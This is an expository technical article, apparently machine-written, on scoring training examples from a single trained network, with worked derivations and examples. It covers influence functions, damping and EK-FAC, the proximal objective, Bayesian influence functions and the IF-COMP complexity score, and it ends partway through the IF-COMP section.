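# Influence-Function and Model-Complexity Scores for Training Points: What One Trained Network Can Show Without Extra Checkpoints

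## Scoring training points: definitions and what each method needs

Training data attribution measures how individual training examples affect a model. Its methods score every example and use the scores to rank the training set. They differ in what the score measures and in what they need to compute it. Some use only the finished network and its data, some need checkpoints from earlier in training, and some need several training runs.

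A training set is the collection of examples from which a network learns. In image classification, an example z is a pair (x, y): a picture x and a label y, such as "frog". The network has parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, which together go by the symbol θ. Given a picture, the network outputs a probability for every possible label. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, usually

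L(z; θ) = −log p(y | x; θ).

A network's loss on an example is about 0.1 if it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss on z lists, for every parameter, how fast that loss would rise if the parameter went up slightly. Training takes a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step against those examples' gradients, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and one complete training is a training run. Two runs on the same data end with different parameters, because the starting values and the order of the examples are usually random. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of a run, and the last checkpoint is the final model. Developers save checkpoints mostly for convenience. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes stopping a run and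 resuming it later from a checkpoint, perhaps on other hardware.

One practical reason to rank training examples is to find bad ones. Label errors occur even in well-known, carefully curated datasets (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*), and attackers can plant harmful examples. If a score puts the bad examples near the top, a person can check a few hundred examples instead of the whole set. People also rank examples to learn which ones led to a prediction, and whether the data support that prediction or it was a fluke. Another use is discarding data. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) discarded half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, without lowering test accuracy, the share of unseen pictures that a network classifies correctly. *Traceprop* (2026) adds copyright analysis,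 privacy analysis and machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model.

Anyone with a finished network and its training data can compute many of these scores, but the scores may be poor. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a simple gradient score from a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. How much can we learn about training examples from one final model, without extra checkpoints or further training runs? On which tasks do its scores rank examples no better than chance, or select data no better than a random draw?

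### Effect on one prediction, and effect on itself

Suppose a network mistakes a deer for a horse, and its developer wants to know which training pictures are responsible. The most direct test is to take one picture out, train again and look at the deer. This is leave-one-out retraining. If θ stands for the original final parameters and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training without example zᵢ, then the influence of zᵢ on a test example z′ is

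I(zᵢ, z′) = L(z′; θ₋ᵢ) − L(z′; θ).

A positive value means that the loss on z′ goes up when zᵢ is missing, so zᵢ helped. A negative value means that zᵢ did harm. Hammoudeh and Lowd use a straight-line fit to show how large the effect of one example can be. The ordinary points follow y = 2x, and a single outlier sits at x = 5, y = 1.2. Adding the outlier tilts the fitted line so far that it predicts all of the data badly.

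This kind of ranking is specific to the chosen prediction. The pictures that matter for the deer may not matter for a ship, though an analyst can sum the influences over many test examples to get an overall score.

A training example can also be scored without a test example, by how unusual or demanding it is. One way is to put zᵢ in the place of z′ and compute the influence of zᵢ on its own loss. This measures how much worse the network would predict the label of zᵢ if it had never seen that example. The prediction would hardly change for an ordinary frog picture, since thousands of other frog pictures support the same label. It would get much worse for a frog labelled "truck", because nothing else in the data supports that label. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity self-influence; other researchers call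 it memorization.

Looking for mislabeled examples among those the network gets wrong often fails once training has finished. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to wrong ones and trained a network on them all. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%, but accuracy on the training set, wrong labels included, was 99.6%. The network had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels, so comparing its predictions with the training labels would reveal very few of them.

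Complexity scores also describe the example rather than its effect on a chosen prediction. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) introduced IF-COMP, the main complexity score here. IF-COMP combines the error on the recorded label with an estimate of how easily the model could fit any other label for the same picture.

The two questions can give very different rankings. The frog labelled "truck" may have the highest self-influence but no effect on the prediction for the deer. Two near-identical deer photographs may strongly affect that prediction, yet each has little leave-one-out influence because the other remains when one is removed. Pruthi and colleagues object to leave-one-out as a definition of importance for this reason. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain where a prediction came from, but much weaker if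 the aim is to decide which picture to delete.

A high self-influence score does not prove that an example is bad, either. A correctly labelled example of a rare animal can score high because few other examples resemble it, which is also why a mislabelled example can score high. This makes the highest-scoring examples awkward to use, since people looking for errors treat them as suspects and people shrinking a dataset usually keep them as the most informative. Paul and colleagues, who kept the high-scoring examples, found that leaving out a small group with the very highest scores improved the trained network, and that the gain was larger when the labels contained errors.

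### Three levels of access

The scores an analyst can compute depend on what they have access to. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three settings and assumes that the training set is available in all of them.

In the setting with the most access, the analyst has the training algorithm and can rerun it on any subset of the data. Leave-one-out retraining is then possible, but it takes one new run per example, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and a careful analyst would repeat each run because results vary by chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a variant by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang that needs fewer runs. It trains each network on a random 70% of the data and compares the networks trained with an example to those trained without it. This still took 4,000 networks for CIFAR-10.

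In the next setting, the analyst cannot rerun the training but has checkpoints, which are parameters saved at several points in the run, along with details such as the step sizes. With these, the analyst can trace how each example changed the network during training. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, does this by summing products of gradients over the checkpoints.

In the final-model-only setting, the training algorithm can't be used and there is no record of the training run. Influence functions fit this setting because they estimate from the final parameters how the model would respond to a small change in one example's weight, and IF-COMP fits it too.

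Wei and colleagues argue that the question to ask about a training example depends on whether one can retrain the model. Someone who can retrain can ask how much the example contributed to the model. That contribution can't be recovered from the final parameters alone, so it makes more sense then to ask how sensitive the model is to the example now. Wei and colleagues propose further training with and without the example as the reference standard for this second question. Much of the literature confuses the two questions, and a score can look poor simply because its testers compared it with the standard for the other question.

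The final-model-only setting is normal for downloaded models, because the people who study a model are usually not the people who trained it. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). An "open-weight" release includes the final parameters, but not necessarily any information about the training that produced them. Fully open releases are the exception. The nonprofit institute Ai2, for example, publishes training data, code and checkpoints with its models (*Who gets to understand AI?*, 2026). For one small language model, it also released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps of early training (*Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*). Developers also have only the final model to work with if they kept no checkpoints and cannot afford to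 train again.

This setting assumes access to the training data, since without it there are no examples to rank, but many people who download models do not have that data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers stricter cases, in which outsiders can only query a model or know only its general design, but it also assumes access to the training data. The paper describes membership inference, which means guessing whether a given example was in the training set, as the task researchers usually turn to when they lack that access. The assumption is safest for a company that has adapted a downloaded model to its own records, since it holds that part of the data even if nobody saved the intermediate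 checkpoints.

### Extra checkpoints and extra training runs

Papers often group together all methods that use more than the final model. For instance, Ng and colleagues compare IF-COMP with TracIn and with GraNd and EL2N, two scores from Paul and colleagues. Their results table marks the other three methods as needing extra checkpoints, but they specify in the text that TracIn needs checkpoints from one run, whereas GraNd and EL2N need several short runs.

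GraNd is the size of an example's gradient early in training, averaged over networks with different random starts. EL2N is the size of the example's error, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, averaged in the same way. For their comparison, Ng and colleagues computed TracIn from ten checkpoints, 20 epochs apart, and computed GraNd and EL2N from ten separate networks after 20 epochs each. Each approach takes 200 epochs of training, but TracIn can use a run that has already happened if someone saved the parameters along the way. GraNd and EL2N require training ten new networks, and checkpoints from a single run cannot replace them. Paul and colleagues found that scores from one network did not work as well as scores averaged over several.

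GraNd and EL2N do not need the final model. Paul and colleagues computed EL2N with one network design and used it successfully to choose training data for another, which suggests that the score describes the dataset more than any particular network. This makes it convenient for shrinking a dataset but less useful for studying one particular downloaded model.

| Method | Parameters it uses | New training runs | What it ranks examples by |
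|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Final model and retrained models | At least one per example | Effect on a chosen prediction, or on the example itself |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints of one run | None | Effect on a chosen prediction, or on the example itself |
| GraNd and EL2N | Early parameters from several runs | About ten short ones | Average gradient or error of the example |
| Influence functions | Final model | None | Effect on a chosen prediction, or on the example itself |
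| IF-COMP | Final model | None | Complexity of the example |

A one-model score is a value for a training example computed from the final model and the data, without earlier checkpoints or a second training run. Influence functions and IF-COMP both give such scores. Methods that start from a finished checkpoint still typically go through the whole training set to compute a gradient for every example, and the more accurate ones make another pass to estimate how the gradients vary together. *Traceprop* states that these passes often take more compute than the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) being analysed.

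### Chance level and random selection

Researchers usually test whether a score finds label errors by planting wrong labels in a dataset, or using a dataset whose errors are already known, and checking how highly the score ranks the mislabeled examples. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen mislabeled example above a randomly chosen correctly labeled one.

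Suppose a score ranks five pictures, two with wrong labels (W) and three with right ones (R), in the order W R W R R, highest first. AUROC is the fraction of the six possible pairs of a W and an R in which the W ranks higher. The first W ranks above all three Rs and the second above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. The order W W R R R would give 100%, and R R R W W would give 0%. The order W R R R W would give 50%, and someone checking from the top would find one error immediately and the other last.

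A random score has an AUROC of 50% on average, which is called the chance level. With five pictures, its AUROC can be far from 50% by luck, but with 50,000 pictures and thousands of wrong labels, it would usually be within a percentage point of 50%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the score is informative but ranks the pictures backwards.

Even when a score has a high AUROC, an inspector may have to check many correct labels to find the wrong ones. If 500 labels out of 50,000 are wrong and the AUROC is 90%, then on average about 4,950 correctly labeled examples rank above each mislabeled one.

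Random selection is the baseline when researchers use a score to discard data. They train a new network on the examples the score favours and compare its test accuracy with that of a network trained on a uniformly random subset of the same size. This test does not use AUROC, and it has no fixed chance level because the random subset's accuracy depends on the dataset and on how much of it remains.

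Papers use the word "random" for both measures. Ng and colleagues write that no method did better than random at finding human labelling errors in CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10. They are referring to AUROC, which ranged from 49.5% to 50.6%. They also write that every method did worse than random when they discarded the largest shares of CIFAR-100, meaning that networks trained on the selected pictures had lower test accuracy than networks trained on a random subset.

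The second result is more damaging for data selection. A score of pure noise would pick a random subset and match the baseline, so a score that does worse must be choosing badly in some systematic way. Paul and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply at extreme levels of pruning and suspect poor coverage. A subset of only the hardest examples can leave out whole groups of ordinary pictures that the test set contains, while a random subset keeps every large group in roughly its original proportion.

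## Influence functions and self-influence from one trained model

An influence function uses calculus to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the trained model's parameters. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much one observation can change a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

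### From a change in weight to a change in loss

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples,

J(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(zⱼ; θ).

Suppose we give one example, zᵢ, a little extra weight ε. The objective becomes J(θ) + ε L(zᵢ; θ), and its minimum moves slightly, to θ(ε), where θ(0) gives the parameters of the model as trained. Setting ε = 1/n amounts to adding a second copy of zᵢ, and setting ε = −1/n amounts to removing zᵢ from the training set.

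The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ; θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε. The first term gives H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of J, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each part of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The second term gives the gradient of the loss on zᵢ, or gᵢ for short, plus a piece multiplied by ε. That piece is zero at ε = 0, which leaves

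H · dθ/dε + gᵢ = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

The inverse Hessian makes the shift depend on the rest of the data. If the average loss curves steeply in some direction, moving that way would raise the loss on many other examples, so the minimum shifts only a little. A gradient of the same size along a nearly flat direction shifts the minimum much further.

The last step turns the shift in parameters into a change in loss. If g′ is the gradient of the loss on a test example z′, then that loss changes at the rate −g′ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ as the weight of zᵢ rises. Removal means a weight change of −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out influence is

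I(zᵢ, z′) ≈ (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

A positive value again means that zᵢ helped. Putting zᵢ in the place of z′ gives its self-influence,

(1/n) gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ,

which is never negative as long as H curves upwards in every direction. The factor 1/n is the same for all examples and does not affect the ranking, so many papers drop it.

Koh and Liang use a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to show what the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, contributes. When they left it out, every training picture of a 7 seemed to help with a test picture of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so any two pictures overlap to some degree. When they included H⁻¹, many of the harmful pictures were 7s, drawn in a way that made the classifier less likely to label the test picture a 7.

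### Leverage and a worked example

Fitting the model y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 0) gives a slope of θ = 14/30 ≈ 0.467. With half the squared residual as the loss, the gradient at each point is −x times its residual, and the curvature of the total loss is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. A point's self-influence is its squared gradient divided by this curvature. For (4, 0), the residual is about −1.87 and the gradient is about 7.47, so the self-influence is 7.47²/30 ≈ 1.86.

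| Point | Residual | Leverage | Self-influence | True rise in its own loss | True rise ÷ self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 1.05 |
| (2, 2) | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.152 | 0.189 | 1.24 |
| (3, 3) | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.768 | 1.332 | 1.73 |
| (4, 0) | −1.87 | 0.53 | 1.858 | 6.258 | 3.37 |

The order is right, but the sizes are too small, and the error grows down the table. The reason is leverage, which measures how strongly the prediction at a point depends on that point's own label. Here it equals h = x²/30. If the label of the last point rose from 0 to 1, the slope would rise by 4/30 and the prediction at x = 4 by 16/30, or about 0.53.

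Without (4, 0), the other three points lie exactly on y = x and the slope becomes 1. The influence function predicts a slope of only 0.716. It goes wrong because of the piece that vanished at ε = 0 in the derivation, which stands for the curvature that the point itself contributes. Once the point is gone, the total curvature is 14 and no longer 30, so the slope moves 30/14 = 2.14 times as far as predicted. In general the factor is 1/(1 − h). A smaller error comes from treating the loss as a straight line when it is a parabola. The two errors together give, for a residual e,

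self-influence = h e², true rise = h e² × (1 − h/2)/(1 − h)².

The correction is close to 1 for low leverage and grows without limit as h approaches 1. It can also change how points rank. A point with leverage 0.1 and residual 3 has a self-influence of 0.90 and a true rise of 1.06, while a point with leverage 0.5 and residual 1.3 has a lower self-influence, 0.85, but a higher true rise, 2.54. Self-influence therefore understates the true rise most for points whose predictions depend mainly on their own labels, which people usually call memorised.

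In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters, which is 1 here. With a thousand points per parameter, the average leverage would be 0.001, and the gap would hardly matter. Many networks have more parameters than training examples, so this reason for ignoring the gap does not apply to them.

### Which assumptions networks break

The derivation assumes that the optimum is unique, that the model has reached it, and that the change is small enough for a first-order estimate. Least squares satisfies the first two conditions exactly, as does logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang tested a logistic regression model of this kind on ten-class digit recognition. They removed 500 training points one at a time, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

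Networks break the first assumption because many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions, so H⁻¹ does not exist. Networks usually break the second assumption too, because developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the equation that began the derivation is false. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, which reverses the sign of an example's estimated effect in those directions.

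The third assumption is closer to true, because one picture out of 50,000 has little weight. However, the leverage example shows that removing a picture can still change its own loss a lot. Removing a large group of examples at once is a much bigger change.

### Damping, the Gauss-Newton matrix and EK-FAC

The usual fix for flat directions is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so H becomes H + λI. Suppose one direction has curvature 10 and another has 0.001. Without damping, inversion multiplies the gradient by 0.1 in the first direction and by 1,000 in the second, so the nearly flat direction dominates the score. With λ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 0.099 and 9.9. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. If λ is much larger than every curvature, the inverse scales all directions almost equally, and the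 score is roughly proportional to the dot product of the gradients, which is called Grad-Dot.

Damping requires no extra computation, but someone has to choose λ, and published choices vary a lot. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses 0.001. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. Damping shrinks all scores by the same factor when there is a single parameter, as in the line above, but it can change the ranking when there are many.

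A small λ does not cure strong downward curvature. For that, most researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix

G = average of JᵢᵀRᵢJᵢ,

where Jᵢ records how the network's outputs on example i change with its parameters, and Rᵢ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network itself as locally linear. Common losses never curve downwards in the outputs, so neither does G, and G + λI always has an inverse. For the straight-line model, G and H are identical. For a classifier with the usual loss, G also equals the Fisher matrix, which averages products of gradients computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions.

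The curvature matrix is far too big to use directly. For a modest image network with two million parameters, it has four trillion entries, or 16 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of parameters (reviewed in Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

Iterative solvers get around this by computing only the product of the inverse with one gradient. Conjugate gradients, a standard solver, goes through the whole training set at every step. LiSSA, a cheaper one, starts from the gradient v and repeats

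r ← v + r − α(G + λI)r,

with G estimated from a few random examples each time and α a small scaling constant. After enough steps, αr is close to the product that we want. Each step costs about as much as computing a gradient. For the digit classifier, Koh and Liang ran ten repeats of 5,000 steps with one example per step, which comes to slightly less than one pass over their 55,000 examples. Networks often need batches, and 5,000 steps on batches of 100 would equal ten passes over CIFAR-10.

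Computing influence on one test prediction is practical. The analyst solves one linear system for the test gradient, then makes one pass over the training set to multiply the result by each training gradient. Self-influence needs a new solve for every training example, because the example's own gradient replaces the test gradient in the formula. Scoring all of CIFAR-10's training set would take 50,000 solves.

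EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, avoids most of that computation by fitting, just once, an approximation of G that is easy to invert. It first ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient of each weight is an incoming activation times a gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC averages the products of activations in one small matrix and the products of output gradients in another, then combines the two as if activations and output gradients were independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have a million each.

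EK-FAC takes a set of directions from the small matrices. Its "eigenvalue correction" is to measure the average squared gradient along each direction and use that as the curvature. To apply the inverse, it rewrites a gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts back.

Fitting takes two passes over the data, or over a sample of it, and one more pass gives the self-influence of every example. The same fit can be reused for any number of test predictions. Grosse and colleagues used this method on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only on some of the layers. At that size, computing gradients for the whole training set would take as much compute as the original training, so they searched a fraction of it and processed many queries together.

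Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's on large models. Their argument assumes that EK-FAC's directions are exactly right and only its curvatures can be wrong, so it leaves out the errors from ignoring interactions between layers. Part of EK-FAC's error also remains no matter how much data is used to fit it, whereas LiSSA's error shrinks with more steps. The experiments of Grosse and colleagues are better evidence. They measured accuracy by agreement with the proximal objective that Bae and colleagues had introduced the year before. On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both were more accurate than the plain gradient product. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

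### What the estimate means in a network

Researchers had found that influence estimates for networks often disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and some called the estimates fragile. To find out where the disagreement comes from, Bae and colleagues trained a network on all the data and picked 20 training examples at random. For each example, they moved from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time.

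1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random start and continuing from the trained parameters, in both cases without the example.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, which is what damping amounts to.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the trained network already minimises.
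4. The linearization error comes from replacing the network and its loss with their first-order and second-order approximations.
5. The solver error is the difference between the exact answer to that simplified problem and LiSSA's answer.

The size of each step is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training set. For logistic regression, all five distances were zero when rounded to three decimal places. For ResNet-20, an image network, on a tenth of the MNIST digit images, the first three were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, and the last two were 0.001 and 0.002. A small language model had larger approximation errors in the last two steps, 5.0 and 3.3, but the gaps in its first three steps were larger still, at 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7.

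Almost all of the disagreement therefore arises before any approximation of the mathematics. The object that remains after the third step is the proximal Bregman response function. For removing zᵢ, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ stands for the trained parameters. The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs. D is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds its straight-line extrapolation from the old ones. For the usual losses, this is equivalent to training on the network's own predictions in place of the recorded labels. The second term raises the loss on zᵢ, and the third is damping. So the objective describes a network that gives up its fit to one example while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible.

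This fixes the derivation because, without the middle term, θˢ is an exact minimum even if training stopped early, so the gradient there is zero. Differentiating as before gives the usual formula with G + λI in place of H. *Steering by Influence*, a 2026 paper on controlling model behaviour, notes in an appendix that damped Gauss-Newton influence is exact for this objective and looks like an approximation only when compared with retraining.

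Bae and colleagues then compared the influence estimates of the change in test loss with the change each procedure produced. The rank correlations between the two on MNIST were as follows.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further without the example | Proximal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
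| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deleted examples per network, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. None of the four correlations with full retraining comes close, while all of the correlations with the proximal objective exceed it, though LeNet's only barely.

Koh and Liang had reported a much better result. They used damping and a convolutional network that had not converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes. That network had just 2,616 parameters, fewer than its training examples. They also retrained from the trained parameters instead of starting again, and they tested the 100 points with the largest estimated influence, whose real effects are easier to distinguish from training noise. Both results can be right, but Bae and colleagues used larger networks and random points, which is closer to how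 people would use the scores on an ordinary network.

It is debatable whether the proximal objective is what people want to know about, but Bae and colleagues have a good case on non-convergence. If training stopped early, continuing without one example improves the fit to all the others, and most of the resulting change is unrelated to the missing example. They checked this by training further twice, once with the example and once without, and taking the difference. On four small datasets, the rank correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.75 for this difference, compared with between −0.14 and 0.57 when they used only the run without the example.

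The warm-start gap matters more when the goal is to learn what an example contributed to the model, because this cannot be determined from the final parameters alone. Choosing λ is also difficult because it appears in both the estimate and the objective used to test it. Changing λ changes both, so close agreement between them cannot show that a given λ is sensible. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their estimates against the proximal objective but did not test how well that objective captures the effects of training. The proximal version has still become the standard interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal version as the alternative.

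A further problem is that Bae and colleagues' finding of tiny linearization error may not apply to self-influence. The leverage gap in the straight-line example is a linearization error, but they deleted random examples and averaged the change in outputs over the whole training set. Influence functions could badly underestimate the effect of an unusual, high-leverage example on its own loss, and this error could barely change that average.

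### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting a matrix

The Bayesian influence function avoids the curvature matrix altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it. Parameters w have a probability proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ L(zⱼ; w) − (γ/2)‖w − θ‖²),

so models that fit the data well and stay close to the trained parameters θ are the most likely. The constant γ sets how tight the cloud is. Giving zᵢ slightly more weight makes models with a high loss on zᵢ less likely. Differentiating the average test loss with respect to that weight gives

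−Cov(L(zᵢ; w), L(z′; w)),

the negative covariance of the two losses over the cloud. If the losses on two pictures rise and fall together as the parameters vary, then more weight on one should lower the loss on the other. (The abbreviation BIF is ambiguous, since Ng and colleagues use Boltzmann influence functions in IF-COMP.)

To first order, this covariance equals the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. Self-influence is then the variance of an example's own loss over the cloud. In the straight-line example with γ = 0, that variance is h e² + h²/2. For the point (4, 0) it equals 2.00, compared with 1.86 before, while the true rise is 6.26. The extra term reflects the curvature of the loss, but the gap due to leverage remains because the covariance still describes a small change in the example's weight.

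In practice Kreer and colleagues draw the models by a kind of noisy training. Each step follows the gradient on a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ and adds random noise. After each step they run the network on every training and test example they want to score and record the loss. For a network with two million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, they took 400 draws, and EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling. On language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 400 training texts and 18 queries, sampling was up to a hundred times faster, because fitting EK-FAC takes too much computation to be worthwhile for so few scores.

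The method also works for layers that EK-FAC cannot handle. Its weakness is the sampling, which depends on γ, the step size and another scaling constant that nobody yet knows how to choose well. In retraining tests it roughly matched EK-FAC on images but did worse on a small language model, even after a wide search over settings. The two methods can also disagree on individual examples. For a query picture of a lemon, pictures of oranges scored as helpful under the Bayesian method but harmful under EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suspect that sampling detected features fruits share, and EK-FAC those that distinguish them.

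Anyone with the final model and the data can produce the sampled models that the Bayesian influence function uses, without a second training run from a new start. These samples are not checkpoints in the usual sense, because they contain no information about how the original training went. The Bayesian influence function is therefore a one-model score in terms of access, but less clearly one in terms of computation. It takes hundreds of gradient steps on the training data and evaluates hundreds of altered networks, so it is closely related to the further training that Wei and colleagues use as a reference standard.

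## IF-COMP: a complexity score built from influence functions

Self-influence depends only on the label that the dataset records for a picture. For each possible label, IF-COMP estimates how far the trained network would shift towards that label if the picture appeared in the training data with that label.

### Code length and regret

IF-COMP comes from the theory of data compression. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose two people both have the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a network that assigns probabilities to labels, they can use short codewords for probable labels and long ones for improbable labels. The ideal codeword for a label of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for p = 1/2 and three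 bits for p = 1/8. This length is the usual training loss, except that the loss uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to one bit.

If the receiver does not have the network, the sender can use a two-part code, sending the network's parameters first and the labels second. When every parameter setting takes the same number of bits to send, the parameters with the lowest training loss give the shortest message, so ordinary training already follows the principle. But the length of the first part depends on an arbitrary choice of how to encode the parameters.

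*Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a code called normalized maximum likelihood that avoids this choice. The code starts with the probability that each possible sequence of labels gets from the model in the class that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from different models, so the code divides each by their sum. The logarithm of that sum is the parametric complexity of the model class, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) interprets as counting how many possible datasets the class can model well.

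That number describes a class of models on an entire dataset, and scoring one example requires a version for a single label. Fogel and Feder (2018), in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*, consider a learner who has a training set and a new input x, and must assign probabilities q(y | x) to its label. They compare the learner with a "genie" who knows the label and picks the model that best fits the training set and the new example together. If θ(y) stands for the parameters refitted with label y, the learner's regret is the extra code length compared with the genie:

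R(q, y) = log p(y | x; θ(y)) − log q(y | x).

The learner does not know y, so Fogel and Feder look for the q whose worst regret over all labels is as small as possible. The solution is predictive normalized maximum likelihood, or pNML:

q(y | x) = p(y | x; θ(y)) / Σ p(y′ | x; θ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The proof is short. Under this rule the regret is the same for every label, namely the logarithm of the sum. Any other rule has to give at least one label a lower probability, and the regret for that label would be higher.

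Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in four tosses, so the fitted probability of heads is 0.75. Refitting with a fifth toss gives heads a probability of 4/5 if that toss lands heads, and tails a probability of 2/5 if it lands tails. pNML divides each of these by their sum, 1.2, and so assigns 2/3 to heads and 1/3 to tails, which is less confident than the original fit. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, one more toss hardly changes the fit, so the sum is 1.0025 and pNML assigns 0.749 to heads.

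The code length of a label under pNML is its stochastic complexity,

Γ(x, y) = −log p(y | x; θ(y)) + log Σ p(y′ | x; θ(y′)).

The first term is the error that remains after fitting the model to the label. The second is the parametric complexity at this input, which does not depend on the recorded label. It is zero if no label would change the fit. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of labels (2.30 for ten classes), which it reaches if the model could fit every label perfectly.

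Fogel and Feder point out that pNML adds an example and tries every label, unlike leave-one-out retraining and older measures of how stable a learning algorithm is. They also object to their own criterion because the learner knows which example is new but the genie does not. They consider averaging over all choices of the new example as a fairer alternative, but could only find upper bounds for the resulting regret.

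### Networks can fit any label

For a large network, exact refitting gives every picture the same parametric complexity. Ng and colleagues took 20 test pictures each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST and paired every picture with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. For each of the 600 pairs, they trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 plus that one example. The network memorised the added example every time, giving its assigned label a probability close to 1. The sum in pNML is therefore about 10 for every picture. As a result, pNML gives each label a probability of about 10%, whether the picture is a clear photograph of a frog or a handwritten 4, which belongs to none of the classes.

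Refitting is therefore useful only if something limits it. *Deep pNML* (2019) fine-tunes only some of the network's layers, and *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) refits a single layer. Zhou and Levine's *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (ACNML, 2020) replaces the training set with an approximate probability distribution over parameters, then takes a few gradient steps for each label.

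Ng and colleagues use the proximal objective from Bae and colleagues, but they lower the loss on the example (x, y) instead of raising it, because they are adding it. The refitted parameters minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) log p(y | x; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

As before, θˢ stands for the trained parameters and D penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training pictures. For this loss, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The refit can no longer memorise an arbitrary label without penalty. If the new picture looks like thousands of frogs in the training set, making the network call it a truck would also change the predictions for those frogs. The network can fit almost any label with little penalty if the picture looks like nothing in the training set.

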